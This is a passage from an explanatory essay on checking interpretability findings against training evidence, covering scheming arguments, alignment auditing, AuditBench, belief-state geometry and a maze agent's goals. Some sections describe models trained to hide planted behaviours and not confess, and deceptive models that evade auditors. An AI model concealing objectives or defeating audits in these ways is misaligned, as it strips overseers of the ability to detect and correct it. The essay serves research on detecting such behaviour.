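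This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the number of schemers alone. It doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, because someone would still have to say what p(m) is. The reply is weaker against Hubinger's version, which weights models by their simplicity, but he then has to defend the claim that deceptive objectives are simpler. Carlsmith himself thinks experiments are the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

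### Which disagreements could internals settle?

Several of the disputed premises are about what a network represents and when. The table lists the ones researchers could study with existing kinds of tool.

| Disputed premise | If deception is likely | If deception is unlikely | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | The model learns about its training while its goals are still crude | The model understands its developers' wishes before it has goals | When each concept becomes readable, and when behaviour starts to depend on it |
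| Long-term goals | They are a small extension of existing proxies | They require abilities that training doesn't reward early | Whether the model's plans reach beyond the current task, and from which checkpoint |
| Developers' wishes | The model works them out afresh when it needs them | The model stores them, and its goals can refer to them | Whether a single reusable feature tracks them across many tasks, and whether ablating it changes what the model aims for |

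None of these measurements would be easy. A probe might show that a model represents its own training, but not that the model acts on this. "Plans reach beyond the current task" also needs a much more precise definition before anyone can look for it. Hubinger mentions an encouraging case in which researchers found a coin detector inside a game-playing agent and saw that it was connected to the agent's actions. But the agent was small, the game was simple, and the researchers already knew that coins mattered.

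He also predicts that deceptive solutions should become more common as the training objective becomes more complicated, which researchers could test on small models. He reasons that aligning a model gets harder as what its developers want becomes more complex, while a deceptive objective stays equally hard to learn. If deceptive solutions didn't become more common across a wide range of objectives, that would be evidence against his account.

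Until someone settles these questions, people who disagree about training will also disagree about what an alarm from a detector that examines a model's internals means. Suppose the detector goes off for 80 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of others. After an alarm, someone who started with a 1 per cent chance of deception would put it at about 14 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent would put it at 94 per cent. If the detector did not go off, the second person would still put it at 17 per cent. In practice, analysts can measure those detection rates only on models that people have made deceptive on purpose, and models that become deceptive by themselves may look different inside.

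### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Hubinger recommended auditing games as a way to practise. One group plants a problem in a model, and another has to find it without knowing what it is. In the tech tree post, he argued that these games are useful because they make researchers work on worst-case questions. An auditor can't choose the part of the model that is easiest to explain.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the risks and possible controls, describes alignment auditing as a structured search for hidden or deceptive objectives, and credits the approach to Marks and colleagues (2025). It divides the methods into three groups. Auditors can search the training data by keyword or meaning, or sort it into clusters, to trace a suspicious behaviour to its source. They can use black-box methods, questioning the model and studying its answers. If they have access to the weights or activations,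 they can also use white-box methods, such as finding suspicious features with a sparse autoencoder and then steering the model with them.

Each kind of evidence could narrow the search for the others. Suppose someone has secretly trained the water company's chatbot to steer customers towards one firm of plumbers. An auditor who searches the training data might find several hundred articles praising that firm, and would then know what to ask the chatbot about. An auditor without the data might notice a feature that activates whenever a customer mentions a leak, then examine the texts that activate it most strongly and find that it tracks the firm's name. However, *AI Deception* describes the problem of coordinating data access, questioning and interpretability as largely unsolved.

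An auditing game in which teams combine methods as they like can't show how much each method contributed. A team that has the training data and an autoencoder may find the objective with one and confirm it with the other, when it might have succeeded with either one alone. Even a comparison between teams is weak evidence when there are only a few, because the teams also differ in skill and luck.

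*AuditBench* (2026) separates the effects of different tools more cleanly. It provides a collection of models with hidden behaviours and measures how often an AI agent identifies the behaviour when given a particular tool. The researchers planted the behaviours by training some models on synthetic documents and others on transcripts of conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples, or KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled as desirable or undesirable.

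The agent did best with scaffolded black-box tools, which organise its questioning of the model. White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and then been through supervised fine-tuning. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 per cent with its default tools to 46.9 per cent, but they still did worse than the best scaffolded black-box tools. They made little difference on models that had learned from transcripts. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there, helped much on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty made the agent less successful.

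The training method strongly affected how often audits succeeded. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of audits of the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, but on only 22.2 per cent of audits of the transcript-trained models with KTO. This 29-point gap is more than four times the average gain from white-box tools where they helped. An auditor who knows how a model might have acquired a bad behaviour can therefore better judge which tools are worth trying and how little a failed search should reassure her. She also needs to know the model's history before relying on internal evidence, because that evidence loses value if training has optimised against it.

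These results are discouraging for interpretability, but they probably overstate how well black-box tools would work on deceptive models. *AuditBench* reports that some of the planted behaviours, including flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, show up in ordinary answers even after the model has learned not to confess to them, so a good set of questions will tend to reveal them. A deceptive model of the kind that worries Hubinger would answer all of those questions well and misbehave only in circumstances that the auditor couldn't stage.

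## How can findings from training and from internals be checked against each other?

Agreement between a finding from training and a finding from internals is good evidence only if the two could have disagreed. An analyst should therefore state in advance which result would count as a failure. Biderman and colleagues use the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and naturalists found it more than four decades later.

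AI researchers can check findings from training and from internals against each other by predicting a network's internals from its training data. They can also retrain the network without certain data, fork a training run, repeat a run with new seeds, or try a method on models whose properties they already know.

### Predicting internals from the data

The analyst predicts from the training data what the activations should look like, writes the prediction down, then trains the network and measures its activations. The prediction fails if the expected structure is missing, or if a scrambled version of the prediction fits just as well.

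Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with small transformers. They generated the training text with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and output a token at each move. The transformer sees only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how likely the machine is to be in each state. Write η for this list of probabilities, called a belief state, and Tₓ for a table of the chances of each move that outputs the token x. After the observer sees x, Bayes's rule gives

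η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ)

where the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their machines outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. The table shows what an observer who joins at an unknown point should believe about the next digit.

| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
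| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the last row, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the row above. A network that merged the two belief states would predict the next digit equally well, but the following digit less accurately. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to keep such states distinct, even though they are trained only to predict the next token.

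Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For the machine in the main experiment, these points form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the machine's output and fitted a linear map from 64 activations to the belief states. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

A map from 64 numbers is flexible enough that it might fit by chance, so the researchers checked for this. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture and starting weights alone can't explain it.

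A stricter test of the theory used another machine, which outputs two random bits and then their XOR. This machine has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. A transformer that represented only its next-token prediction would merge states with the same prediction. Distances between the belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between their representations in the transformer, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31 per cent.

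For this machine, the structure appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, and not in the final layer or any other single layer. They have a good explanation, which is that a network can drop a distinction before its output if the next token doesn't depend on it. Still, a theory that doesn't specify the layer lets researchers search other layers after a failure. A written forecast should name the layers and the minimum fit that would count as success.

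The theory also doesn't imply that the map should be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The linear structure therefore reflects what gradient descent tends to find, as well as what the data require.

These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The researchers didn't test whether the transformers use the structure to make predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to pairs of agents that respond to each other, and part of its hypothesis is that networks do use these representations.

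### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the same theory on text closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states. At each token, the variable had a 95 per cent chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea steered the model along a different autoencoder feature in each state, using eight unrelated features. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million weights on the documents alone.

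An ideal observer with full knowledge of the writer could name the current state 76 per cent of the time. A linear readout from the new network's activations was right 58 per cent of the time. Jerpelea also trained a control network on documents in which the variable could jump to any other state, and a readout from that network reached 52 per cent on the original documents. Most of the new network's accuracy therefore came from recognising how each state affects the text, and only a little from having learned the ring. Before the variable's first move in a document, when knowing the ring doesn't help, the two networks did equally well, as the theory implies.

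When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, the eight averages also formed a circle in the ring's order, but this may not show that the activations represent the ring. Just after a move, the activations still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and those traces alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first move, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

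A targeted search still found a weaker circle, which explained 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. The true order did better than any of the other 2,519 ways to arrange eight states in a ring. In the control networks, the true order ranked near the middle. The effect is modest, though, as the typical ordering would explain about 29 per cent. This is because a circle takes up two of the seven dimensions in which eight averages can differ.

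### Forecasts about a maze-solving agent

Predictions about a network's goals are less precise, because they can't be calculated from a formula. In the 2023 post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast his team's findings before the team published them. Team members had recorded their own predictions during the project.

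The team was studying a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. Turner favoured shard theory, the view that training produces several goals, each active in situations like those where it earned reward. The alternative he listed was that the network plans towards a single objective. Four readers put the probability of this at 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 per cent.

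Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, concluded that the agent has several goals. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, where the cheese had been during training. In mazes where it had to choose between them, three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would.

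The team found 11 channels halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They replaced these channels with copies from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must carry something else as well.

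The 80 per cent forecast was clearly bad if we accept the team's conclusion. But one question asked only what the team "will conclude", and a reader answered "conclude what you want". A forecast of what researchers will conclude can succeed because they share the forecaster's assumptions.

In the most striking result, the team could often draw the mouse to a part of the maze by setting the matching activation, one of 32,768, to a large positive value. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post that announced the first results, reports that Turner tried this before recording a prediction. Readers had forecast whether small edits could steer the mouse in at least 75 per cent of mazes, but the team had no statistics to check those forecasts. The edits worked well for targets at the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

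Another reader asked whether the team had written conditional predictions, such as what they would expect if a given assumption were false. Without such predictions, a researcher can explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumption behind it.

Turner also argued that the results refuted a rival view that training selects strictly for goals that earn the most reward. Going to the corner didn't earn reward by itself, so under that view the agent should always have gone on to the cheese. Another reader doubted that anyone holds such a strong version of the view. The failed prediction would be stronger evidence against the rival view if one of its supporters had made it.

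### Retraining without the suspected data

To test whether certain training data produced a mechanism, an analyst retrains the model without them and looks for the mechanism again. As a control, she does the same after removing an equal amount of randomly chosen training data instead. Her claim fails if the mechanism forms just as readily without the suspected data, or if removing the random data has the same effect.

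A researcher also has to say whether she means that the training data are necessary or merely helpful. For example, deleting the texts with the most influence on induction heads delayed the heads' formation but didn't prevent it, so those texts seem helpful but not necessary.

Because results vary by chance between seeds, this check requires training many networks. At the water company, 13 of 20 networks trained with a certain batch of emails learned the punctuation rule, compared with 8 of 20 trained without it. That difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 60 networks of each kind.

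### Forking a training run

Experimenters can remove much of this noise by continuing training from copies of one checkpoint and changing a single factor in some of them, such as the weight decay or one batch of data. In several other copies, they should change only the random seed. If the copies with the changed factor differ from the seed-only copies no more than the seed-only copies differ from one another, the factor has had no detectable effect.

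The experimenters then have to decide whether two copies still work the same way. One approach is to mix their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from network A to network B. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two networks' losses. If there is almost no barrier, the networks are linearly connected.

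Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used this test on the fine-tuned text classifiers that Saphra described as falling into clusters. All the classifiers started from the same copy of BERT. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some classifiers relied on the shortcut of checking for shared words, which would lead them to accept "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat".

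Classifiers that used the shortcut tended to be linearly connected to each other, as did those that avoided it, but barriers separated the two groups. Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers on ordinary sentences, where the shortcut usually works. Even so, a classifier's group predicted its accuracy on sentences designed to expose the shortcut. But the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, which may partly explain the barriers.

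Two networks can be linearly connected and still follow different rules. Suppose the water company's networks calculate an urgency score w₁c + w₂p, where c is 1 for urgent content and p is 1 for exclamation marks. Network A has weights (1, 0) and network B has (0, 1). If c and p always agree in the archive, every mixture of A and B scores the archive correctly, and the barrier is zero. But A and B give different scores to an urgent message without exclamation marks, like the one from the customer with water running down the wall behind her fuse box.

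A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that their rules differ. A network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using one unit for each term, with input weights (1, −1). If you swap the two units, the weights become (−1, 1) and the network computes the same function. But halfway between these two versions, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

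Networks that start from different weights may well order their units differently. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connection typically requires that the networks share the early part of training or that their units be realigned. The test is therefore more informative about forks of one run than about separate runs.

A curved path of low loss between two networks doesn't show that they share mechanisms. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that a continuous low-loss path always exists between two networks that both minimise the loss, even if their mechanisms are completely different. It also found that when fine-tuning broke the linear connection to the original model, the fine-tuned model behaved differently on altered inputs. It conjectures that linear connection and similar mechanisms are linked in general.

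### New seeds and better baselines

A mechanism found in one network could be specific to its random seed. To check, the analyst trains more networks with the same recipe but different seeds and repeats the whole analysis. She has to decide beforehand how many of the networks must have the mechanism, and whether it counts as the same if it appears in different neurons.

Finding a mechanism in a few seeds is weak evidence that training reliably produces it. If only 60 per cent of seeds produce the mechanism, five networks in a row will still have it about 8 per cent of the time. Biderman and colleagues note that seeds matter particularly near the threshold where an ability emerges, because chance sorts models there into clusters that generalise differently. Mini and colleagues found mostly consistent effects of distance across more than a dozen maze networks, but these were trained with the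 cheese in regions of different sizes. The result is therefore better evidence that the effects survive a change of training recipe than that they survive a change of seed.

The analyst should also apply her method to an untrained network, because autoencoders find readable features even in random networks. If she gets the same result, she has learned nothing about training. A stricter baseline is a network trained on similar data without the structure in question. Jerpelea's network trained on unsteered text could still predict the hidden state better than chance, because the eight features occur in ordinary writing, and a comparison with an untrained network would have missed this.

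### Models with known properties

Researchers can plant a property in some models, leave others alone, and give both to an analyst who doesn't know which is which. The analyst's method fails the test if it misses the planted property or reports it in the untouched models.

Success on planted properties may not carry over to natural ones. In the auditing experiments, an agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. A method should therefore work on properties that arose in different ways. The most artificial way is to fine-tune a model on examples of a bad behaviour. The maze agent is closer to a natural case, since its attraction to the corner came from where the cheese had been during training, and nobody trained it to ignore cheese. The shortcut in Juneja and colleagues' classifiers arose unintentionally from ordinary fine-tuning.

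A method that finds a planted property may still miss a natural one with a weaker effect. Jerpelea's hidden variable affected each token only slightly, which Jerpelea thinks is why the ring wasn't more prominent in the activations. Researchers who want a planted property to show up in tests will tend to make its effect stronger than that, and nobody knows how weak the effects of important natural properties are.

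### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose the training record suggests that a network relies on the content of emails, but ablation suggests that it relies on exclamation marks. This disagreement has at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different next test.

| Possible cause | Next test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The training record is incomplete | Go through the saved checkpoints | The mechanism appears at a point where the record shows nothing that could explain it |
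| The tool is faulty | Use it on a network whose rule is known | It gives the wrong answer there too |
| The seed is unlucky | Train more networks with the same recipe | Most of them read the content |
| The theory is wrong | Change the factor that the theory treats as decisive | The network's rule doesn't change as expected |

It makes sense to test the tool first, because that usually takes the least compute. In the maze project, for example, the team expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was far from the top-right corner. Their regression gave the opposite sign, but this didn't necessarily mean their theory was wrong. The distances in the regression were correlated, which can produce misleading signs.

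The team therefore repeated the regression with 200 random selections of variables. The unexpected effect often changed sign, but the effects of the two distances from the fork to the cheese never did. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, concluded that the unexpected effect was an artefact.

The same re-analysis weakened the evidence for a prediction that had seemed to succeed. The team had used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the length of the path. It did in the original regression, but in a second set of 10,000 runs it didn't help in some of the regressions, and Grietzer rated the evidence for the effect as weak. The team would have missed this if they had re-examined only the result that surprised them.

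People sometimes accept a result but disagree about how to interpret it. One reader asked why the team described a cheese-tracking channel as part of the mouse agent's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. Steering the agent by editing the channel doesn't settle this, because false information about the cheese's position would also move the agent. Retraining the agent to avoid cheese might help. If the same edit then drove the agent away from the targeted location, the channel would look more like a record of position.

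### When the findings agree

Bayes's rule shows how much two findings are worth together. All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the water company's chatbot steers customers to a plumbing firm called Rapid. She then makes two findings:

- The training data contain many texts that seem to praise Rapid. This is three times as likely if the chatbot favours the firm.
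- A feature for "Rapid" becomes active when customers mention leaks. This is five times as likely if the chatbot favours the firm.

If the findings are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 3 × 5 = 3.75

This is a probability of about 79 per cent. But "rapid" is also an ordinary word, and both findings assume that it refers to the firm. If plumbing texts often praise a "rapid" repair, the data search will pick them up, and the chatbot may have a feature for speed that becomes active at leaks. Once she has the finding from the data, the feature is then less of a surprise. If it is only twice as likely under her suspicion, given the finding from the data, the result is

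odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 3 × 2 = 1.5

or 60 per cent.

To see how five can become two, take 1,000 chatbots that don't favour the firm, of which 300 show the finding from the data and 180 show the feature. If the findings were independent, 18 per cent of the 300 would also show the feature. But suppose the ordinary word produces both findings in 124 of the chatbots, and about 11 others show both by coincidence. Then 135 of the 300, or 45 per cent, show the feature. If 90 per cent of chatbots that do favour the firm show the feature, the ratio falls from 90/18 = 5 to 90/45 = 2.

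The auditor can read the texts to see whether they are about the firm. If they are, and the ordinary word hasn't produced the findings, the probability that the chatbot favours the firm rises to about 94 per cent (assuming that the confusion is equally common among chatbots that do favour the firm, and that 90 per cent of those show each finding). This is higher than 79 per cent because she has ruled out the main source of false alarms, so testing a shared assumption can be more useful than making another finding.

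Such assumptions are often harder to see in research. Both analysts may have tested only the rule somebody happened to think of, used the same language model to label their examples, or taken their test inputs from the same archive.

### Cost and access

Retraining takes too much compute to be practical except at small scale. Training the company's 120 networks takes 120 times as much compute as training one. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed to check one claim this way about a model with 1 billion weights could instead train a single model about eleven times as large. Twenty forks that start 90 per cent of the way through a run take only as much compute as two full runs, but they can't be used to test anything that happened before the fork.

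Access is the other obstacle, because most of the checks need more than the final weights.

| Check | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting internals from the data | A description of the data precise enough to yield a prediction |
| Retraining without certain data | All the data in order, the code, the settings and the compute |
| Forking a run | An earlier checkpoint, the optimiser's saved state and the data that came next |
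| Repeating with new seeds | The recipe and the compute, or several finished runs |
| Testing on known models | Permission to fine-tune copies of the model |

Pythia meets most of these needs for models of up to 12 billion weights, and *PolyPythias* adds training runs with new random seeds for the smaller ones. The OLMo models also come with their training data and checkpoints, though the larger ones are expensive to retrain. Outsiders can use suites like these to learn how reliable a method is. Biderman and colleagues cite one study in which high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, which gives some hope that results from smaller models will hold for larger ones.

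To check a commercial model, auditors would need its weights and at least the following parts of its history: the data sources and filtering rules, a selection of checkpoints, and a record of each stage of fine-tuning. A developer that won't release these could run the checks itself. The auditor would write down the prediction and what would count as failure, then choose the checkpoints and seeds, so that the developer couldn't select the runs that came out well.
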